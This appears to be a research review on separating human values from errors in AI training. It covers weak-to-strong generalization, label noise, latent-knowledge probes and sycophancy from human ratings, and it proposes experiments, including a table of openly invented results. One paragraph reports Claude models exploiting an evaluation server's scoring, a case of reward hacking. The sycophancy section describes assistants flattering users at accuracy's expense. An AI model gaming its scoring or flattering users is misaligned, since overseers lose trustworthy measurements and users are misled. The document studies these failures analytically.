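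Li and Cai also prove a result closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's. Adding any function h to the intended answers f and subtracting it from the errors e leaves every label unchanged, since (f + h) + (e − h) = f + e. They construct two cases with identical labels. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student worse than that supervisor in one case and better in the other. More unlabelled examples can't distinguish the cases, but some correct labels can. The number of correct labels needed depends on how many relevant possibilities remain, not on how complicated the student is.

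*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about medical images labelled by a vision-language model. It divides a student model's error into one part that shrinks with more labels of any quality and another that comes from the labeller's systematic mistakes. Only verified labels reduce the second part. With unlimited flawed labels, the remaining error is the same for every architecture that can represent the labeller's behaviour. On this account, a helpful inductive bias can delay the learning of a systematic error, but enough flawed data will overcome the bias.

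Real training stops long before that limit, so the order in which a network learns things still matters. According to the review of earlier work in *Shape of Thought* (2025), networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they memorise noise. Language models also tolerate many isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, but even a few logical errors that corrupt all the later steps harm them considerably. For a related reason, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training strong models excessively on weak labels. However, stopping early does little to keep a network from learning the preference for long answers, because that preference is itself a consistent pattern.

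Most of these supervisors are machines or formulas. One study of human labels concerns word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. For a decade, systems trained on a standard collection called SemCor scored between 79% and 83%. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) had a leading language model relabel the collection, then retrained three standard systems without changing anything else. Their accuracy rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled, so flawed labels, and not only the systems' designs, had limited their accuracy. But correcting random errors would also help, so this doesn't show how many of the errors the systems had learned as rules.

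Several recent methods try to find the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict, from a model's internal activity, which of a weak supervisor's labels are reliable. For supervisors that rely on misleading clues, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. Confidence is a useful guide when the student is more accurate than its supervisor, but much less useful when both make the same mistake. *SIMIT* (2026) similarly distinguishes label errors unrelated to the input, which leave the best solution unchanged up to quite high error rates, from errors concentrated on the model's existing mistakes, which reinforce those mistakes.

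The highest recent PGR comes from a 2026 experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two people spent seven days improving on published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. A team of Claude models then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. The models could use an evaluation server to guide their search with scores based on correct answers. Anthropic also found that the models exploited the scoring in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. The result is better evidence that a search can succeed when success can be measured than that a student can recognise its supervisor's errors unaided.

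### Correct answers in models trained to make errors

A network that has learned to reproduce an error may still represent the right answer internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never".

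Mallen and colleagues then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on only Alice's easier questions and tested them on Bob's harder ones. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best type of probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's hard questions, so it recovered 75% of the gap between those two. Without the change in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%.

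So a model can learn a systematic error without losing the correct answer. But these models were also trained to give the correct answer for Alice, and the names marked which labels were reliable. Ordinary raters' mistakes have no such marker. Burns and colleagues provide some evidence for this harder case. Probes trained on correct labels scored 72% on average before the student saw any flawed labels and 78% after it had trained on them. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find, though the researchers still needed correct labels to find them.

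Some methods look for truth in a model without using labels, for instance by searching for an internal quantity that changes consistently between a statement and its negation. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, these methods found a quantity but could not determine which end of it meant "true", so identifying the sign required labelled examples. Similarly, behaviour alone does not determine the sign of a learned reward.

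Another approach is to discard people's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models on their own labels. On one task where pretrained models far outperform people, five human annotators scored 60%, while the method reached 80%, as high as training on correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability.

The same paper includes a task designed to make its method fail. Suppose someone prefers any poem that contains the word "sun." Asking a model only which poem is better gives it no information about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. Removing human labels removes the raters' errors, but it also removes the only information about tastes that the model couldn't predict without them. This may be worthwhile when the model is learning facts, but when it is learning one person's values, the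 labels contain much of what it was supposed to learn.

Similar difficulties arise even for factual questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that train only on easy questions. None performed reliably when some other feature was more prominent than truth, when the training set was unbalanced, or when some questions had no well-defined answer. In questions about whether someone made a mistake, some other feature is often more prominent than truth, and there is often no well-defined answer.

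### Sycophancy as a learned error

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, is probably the best-known candidate for a human error that language models have learned from ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, and also found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

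A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an otherwise equal one that doesn't. The usual formula for fitting a reward model gives the agreeing answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Further training raises the odds of high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model agreed half the time and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so the trained model agrees 98% of the time.

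The same arithmetic can also correct errors. If raters choose an accurate answer over a flattering one 60% of the time, training makes the accurate answer nearly certain. Sycophancy should therefore be worst where raters can't easily check the facts and so choose based on agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement if the original model's agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its other answers. The outcome thus depends on both the raters and what the model had already learned.

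The evidence for the whole chain is incomplete. Some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after training on human feedback, but according to the same paper, it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible. Pretraining could contribute too, since people often agree with each other in writing out of politeness. Burns and colleagues' test with the stated opinion shows how easily fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat what it has just read, but it doesn't establish that ratings teach assistants to do so.

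Using more raters helps only if their errors are independent. If five raters each make independent errors 20% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 6% of the time. If a shared influence makes all five err on the same items, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement makes the bad labels look reliable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises this concern about working conditions that raters share.

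*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because asking which answer is better always mixes quality with agreeableness. This is plausible if the added data are more comparisons of the same kind, but it is too strong as a general claim. Developers could collect comparisons in which the agreeable answer is plainly wrong and give raters the means to check it. This would supply the correct labels that Li and Cai's result requires.

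They would also be deciding when a preference for agreement is an error. Someone who shares a first poem and prefers the encouraging reply may be getting what they wanted. Someone who asks whether a wild mushroom is safe and prefers to hear "yes" is making a mistake if the mushroom is poisonous. In both cases, the label records only that the person preferred the agreeable answer.

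## Experiments that could decide the question

If asked why a student turned in a paper late, a current language model will probably say that the student misjudged how much work it would take. That answer could come from the model's inductive bias, its training text or its designers' assumptions, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. A useful experiment needs a case where these explanations predict different results.

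If inductive bias is responsible for separating values from errors, networks should tend towards the intended split even when their training data contain no talk of wants or mistakes, and changing the architecture should change how often they find it. If the training text is responsible, adding more talk of wants and mistakes should improve the split, and networks with very different designs should end up with similar splits after training on the same text. If the designers' assumptions are responsible, more behavioural data won't help until someone supplies an assumption, and supplying the opposite assumption should produce the opposite split. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is compatible with all three outcomes, because it shows that many splits fit the same behaviour but doesn't show which one gradient descent will find.

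### Networks that learn from simulated people

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built much of what such an experiment needs. Their simulated agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid containing four objects, and each agent had its own reward for each object. They also built an observer, ToMnet, from three networks. One condenses an agent's past walks into a short list of numbers, another condenses the current walk so far, and the third uses both to predict what the agent will do next. ToMnet is trained only to predict behaviour, so it doesn't have to infer the agents' rewards.

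When ToMnet summarized each agent's past walks in only two numbers, agents that preferred the same object got similar numbers. In later experiments, agents could see only a small area around them, which gave them false beliefs. In a version of a test that psychologists use with children, an agent saw its preferred object and walked away, and the object then moved while out of sight. ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would head back to the object's old location. In a broader set of such cases, its predictions were much the same even when no object had ever moved during training.

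This is good evidence that a network can learn from behaviour alone how desires and false beliefs combine to produce actions. It provides little evidence about the intended split, because nothing in the list marks an object as liked or avoided, and the researchers found the preferences by colouring each agent's point according to the reward they had given that agent. ToMnet could output an agent's beliefs only after training on the agents' own reports of them. In the harder tasks, preferences and other traits separated into different numbers only after Rabinowitz and colleagues penalised the amount of information in the list.

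### Planting the truth and counting the signs

A stricter version would measure what happens when a helper acts on the inferred wants. Suppose researchers simulate thousands of dieters, each with a fixed taste score for each of 20 foods. Half of the foods are tempting, and every dieter adds 2 points to a tempting food's score when it is in view. One transformer, the scorer, takes a dieter's past choices and outputs a score for each food on offer. Another, the chooser, uses those scores to predict the choice. The researchers train both from scratch solely to predict choices, then have a helper serve whichever food received the higher score from the scorer.

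Both transformers need data on which foods are tempting and in view. If only the chooser had this data, the scorer couldn't raise the score of cake at the window, and the designers would have decided in advance that temptation is an error. The design does rule out the indifferent split, because the chooser receives information about the dieter only through the scores.

The test consists of 100 choices at the window and 100 advance orders. In each, the dieter wants one food one point more than the other. Temptation makes the dieter take the wrong food in 40 of the choices at the window and none of the advance orders. The regrets in the table follow from these figures. The last three columns are invented results for 200 random starts, all of which predict the choices equally well.

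| Split the network finds | Regret at the window | Regret when ordering ahead | Invented result: no preference | Invented result: human-like boundary, random sign | Invented result: human-like boundary and sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 0 | 50 runs | 96 runs | 170 runs |
| Temptation counted as a taste | 40 | 0 | 49 runs | 4 runs | 12 runs |
| Intended, with the sign reversed | 100 | 100 | 51 runs | 97 runs | 10 runs |
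| Temptation counted as a taste, with the sign reversed | 60 | 100 | 50 runs | 3 runs | 8 runs |

In the "no preference" result, the networks treat temptation as a taste about as often as they treat it as an error, so their inductive bias doesn't help. In the "random sign" result, they nearly always separate temptation from taste, but half of them score the unwanted foods highest. This would support a human-like bias, and the signs should split evenly because of the symmetry between rewards and planners. If the networks also got the sign right, something must have broken the symmetry, possibly a one-sided activation in the network or information about wants that leaked into the data. The researchers should check for a leak first.

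At the window, average regret is almost the same for "no preference" (50.3) and "random sign" (50.2), so it would not distinguish the two cases. But if the researchers learn which of two foods one dieter prefers, they can reverse the scores of every network that has the sign wrong. Average regret then falls to 19.8 for "no preference" and 1.4 for "random sign".

The experiment also needs enough random starts to distinguish a real bias from chance. If each run has a 50% chance of getting the sign right, about 100 of 200 runs will do so, and rarely fewer than 86 or more than 114. The 2019 gridworld experiment used 10 runs. With that number, chance alone would produce eight or more correct signs in about one of every 18 experiments.

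The researchers should also swap the sizes of the two transformers. If temptation always ends up in the larger one, the result reflects how the designers distributed capacity. They should then repeat the test with other errors, such as those of the simulated walkers from Shah and colleagues, who published their code.

### Planting preferences by instruction

Another way to plant wants is to tell a language model what to value, as Abels and colleagues did in their three games. Their method is *structural*, meaning that they write the equations for preferences and errors themselves and estimate only the numbers in them. The estimates therefore depend on several assumptions:

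- A character values a weighted combination of its own money, the other player's money, the gap between the two, and the environment.
- The sizes of the main weights add up to one. Without this rule, doubling every weight and halving the precision of the character's choices would leave its behaviour unchanged.
- The precision can't be negative, so apart from a habit of repeating or switching moves, a character never favours the options it values less.
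- Good planning is more likely than bad planning before any evidence arrives. If selfishness and short-sightedness explain a small contribution equally well, the estimate leans towards selfishness.
- The character knows the rule that the other player follows, so a false belief about that player can't pass for a preference.

The ban on negative precision, like Shah and colleagues' assumption that people are close to optimal, rules out explaining the same choices by reversing both a person's values and how they act on them. Without the ban, a character in a one-round game who cares only about the money gap would make the same choices if they disliked inequality and picked the option they preferred as if they liked inequality and reliably picked the option they liked less.

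With these assumptions in place, the estimated weights agreed fairly well with the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game. The exact weights were less stable: characters told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in one game but 0.42 in another, where players drew on a shared resource. A model fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a model that assumed characters followed their instructions perfectly, which suggests that the method captures more than behavior specific to one game. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making. Their results show that the assumptions suit these language models reasonably well, but not that the choices would have revealed the preferences without them.

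### Removing talk of wants and mistakes

Liu, Geng and colleagues found that language models agreed with people about bags of candy, but the models may have learned this from their training text. To test this, researchers could train models on collections of text that differ only in the share that attributes wants or mistakes to people, such as 0%, 1% or 10%.

Filtering ordinary text wouldn't produce a true 0% condition, because "she finally reached the station" implies a goal, and "he missed the bus" also implies a failure. It would be safer to generate the text from a simulated town, where a program writes every sentence and records whether that sentence mentions a want or a mistake. The 0% version would replace the sentences that do with equally long ones about what people did.

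A model trained on the 0% version won't have learned the words "want" and "mistake", so the researchers can't test it with questions that use them. They could instead give every model the same 20 examples of helping someone who forgot something, then test whether it picks the right help for people who give in to temptation. In an invented example where guessing scores 50%, a transformer might score 52%, 80% and 90% in the three conditions, and an LSTM 51%, 79% and 89%. The training text would then explain nearly all of the differences in score. If the transformer instead scored 80% in the 0% condition and the LSTM still scored 51%, the architecture would matter a great deal. If both scored 80% in that condition, the 20 examples may have been enough by themselves, which the researchers could check by giving the same examples to networks with no pretraining.

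Removing a kind of sentence from the training data also removes a kind of prediction, which can have its own effect. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities without giving them the coordinates. Networks trained on a single task represented the cities quite differently from one another, but networks trained on two or three tasks represented them similarly, even when those networks had no task in common. Learning to predict both acts and explanations might therefore make networks' representations more similar whatever the explanations contain. A control could keep the explanations but shuffle them between people. Researchers would also need to check signs separately, because Park's similarity score doesn't change when every number in a representation reverses its sign.

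Theory offers little guidance on which architectures to compare. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes matching architectures to data as largely trial and error, and lists characterising the architectures' inductive biases as future work.

### Seeing what a network extends to new cases

A trained network's inductive bias shows in how it generalises from a little new information. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a network's bias matches a structure that might underlie the data, such as the board position in a game. The researcher makes up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that structure, for instance by assigning 0 or 1 to each position at random, then fine-tunes the network on each dataset and checks its answers for other inputs. If the bias matches the structure,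 two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should get the same answer, and sequences that lead to different positions should often get different answers.

Vafa and colleagues' main example is planetary motion. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict simulated orbits with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on force strengths in 10,000 solar systems and, for each of five samples, searched for the formula that best summarised its predictions. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and one contained a single mass and no distance. A comparison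 model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

A network that predicts purchases perfectly might likewise lack any single account of what a dieter wants. To test this, researchers could fine-tune it on made-up labels for a few people and see who else gets the same label. Suppose Ana orders salad ahead but buys cake at the window, Ben chooses salad both times, and Cal chooses cake both times. If the network learns a label for Ana and then tends to give Ben the same one, it groups people by what they order ahead, as the intended split does. If it tends to give Cal that label instead, it groups them by what they buy at the window.

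Vafa and colleagues also tested networks with no pretraining, which helps separate the effects of architecture from those of earlier learning. In a task that involved tracking a walker along a line with five positions, pretraining raised the score for treating equivalent sequences alike from 0.27 to 0.48 in a transformer, and from 0.46 to 0.78 in an LSTM. In the board game Othello, the transformer scored about 0.7 with or without pretraining.

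The failure with the planets depended partly on the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into thousands of bins, and the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used continuous coordinates in a simplified version of the problem, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the transformer received. A simple probe could read the force almost exactly from the activity of a transformer that received two positions. When the transformer received 100, the probe could read the shape of the elliptical orbit almost exactly but the force less well, and the transformer predicted better than it did with two.

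In this case, a design choice clearly determined which of two explanations of the same data the network learned. The result also suggests that the more accurate network needn't have the deeper explanation. But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues tried restricting the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only the current position and the one before it. Designers would need to know some general difference between wants and errors before they could build a similar restriction to separate them.

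A network can also fail this kind of test even if it has the right structure. Park added 100 invented cities to a transformer that had learned all seven of his tasks. Teaching it the distances to the new cities didn't help it use those cities in the other tasks, but teaching it the angles helped with all the other tasks. Researchers would therefore need to try several kinds of label before concluding that a network doesn't represent wants.

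### Changing wants and errors inside the network

Researchers could also use probes to look for wants and errors directly. One probe might measure a dieter's taste for cake from a network's activity, and another the pull of cake in view. The researchers would then change one of these quantities while the network runs. Suppose the dieter gives salad 1 point and cake 0, and cake gets 2 more points when it is in view. Removing that bonus should switch the network's predicted purchase at the window from cake to salad and leave its predicted advance order as salad. Raising the taste for cake to 2 should switch the predicted advance order to cake. If the researchers can't change one quantity without the other, the network probably doesn't represent them separately.

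An experiment has to change the quantities as well as read them. Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe can read several structures from a network, it doesn't show which one the network uses. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used a probe to read the force with an R² of about 0.9 even in the network that seemed to rely on ellipses.

Even if the changes succeed, they won't show which part the network treats as the error, so the network also has to order food on the dieter's behalf. If it uses the intended split, removing the temptation bonus should change its prediction of what the dieter will buy, but not its order. If the order changes too, the network is treating temptation as a taste. Of all these experiments, this one bears most directly on whether an assistant would rely on the separation when it acts.

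### Cases where people disagree

Nearly everyone agrees that missed deadlines and forgotten errands are mistakes, so they are easy cases. Someone who pays for a gym for years without going may be planning badly, or may be happy to pay for the feeling that they could go. People also disagree about whether a preference for certainty in the Allais paradox is an error or a value.

Researchers could train networks with different designs and different text on only the easy cases, then compare their answers about the gym member. If the networks broadly agreed, that would suggest that errors form a natural group. If only networks that share training text agreed, that would suggest that the text sets the boundary between values and errors.

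The intended split depends on considered judgements, so the researchers should ask people for their answers both before and after they hear a good argument for the other side. Suppose 60 out of 100 people call the membership a mistake at first, and 55 still do after hearing the argument. A network that gives "mistake" a probability of 55% has learned the state of opinion, but one that gives 99% is treating the question as settled when people still disagree.

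### Agreement with people and correctness

The experiment with simulated dieters also depends on opinion, because what the researchers planted includes their own decision about what counts as an error. They could describe the same program as a simulation of people who enjoy cake more when it is in front of them and never make mistakes. Every purchase would be the same, so the networks would learn the same thing. But the 170 runs that produced the intended split in the table would now have a regret of 40 at the window, and the 12 that classified temptation as a taste would have none.

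Real people have no program that researchers can inspect, so to check a proposed split between values and errors, researchers can ask people, study what they regret or apply a theory of rational choice. Each of these methods relies on normative assumptions. Experiments can therefore show whether a network separates values from errors where people do, and whether its architecture or its training text is responsible, but not whether people separate them in the right place.

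One reply is that agreement with considered human judgement is enough. On this view, that judgement defines the intended split between values and errors, so a network that matches it in new cases has found the split, and there may be no further fact for it to get wrong. For example, if a dieter is glad, after thinking it over, to have been given salad, the helper doesn't need proof that the dieter really wants salad.

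This is convincing for the bakery and the late paper, where reflection probably changes few minds. It is less convincing for the gym member, whose reflections might go either way, and it offers no standard for situations nobody has thought about yet. Researchers could reduce the second problem by recording a network's classifications now and asking the same people again a year later. If the gym member has cancelled by then and calls the membership a waste, a network that had classified it as a mistake would have predicted that judgement. Someone would still have to decide that the later judgement counts for more than the earlier one.
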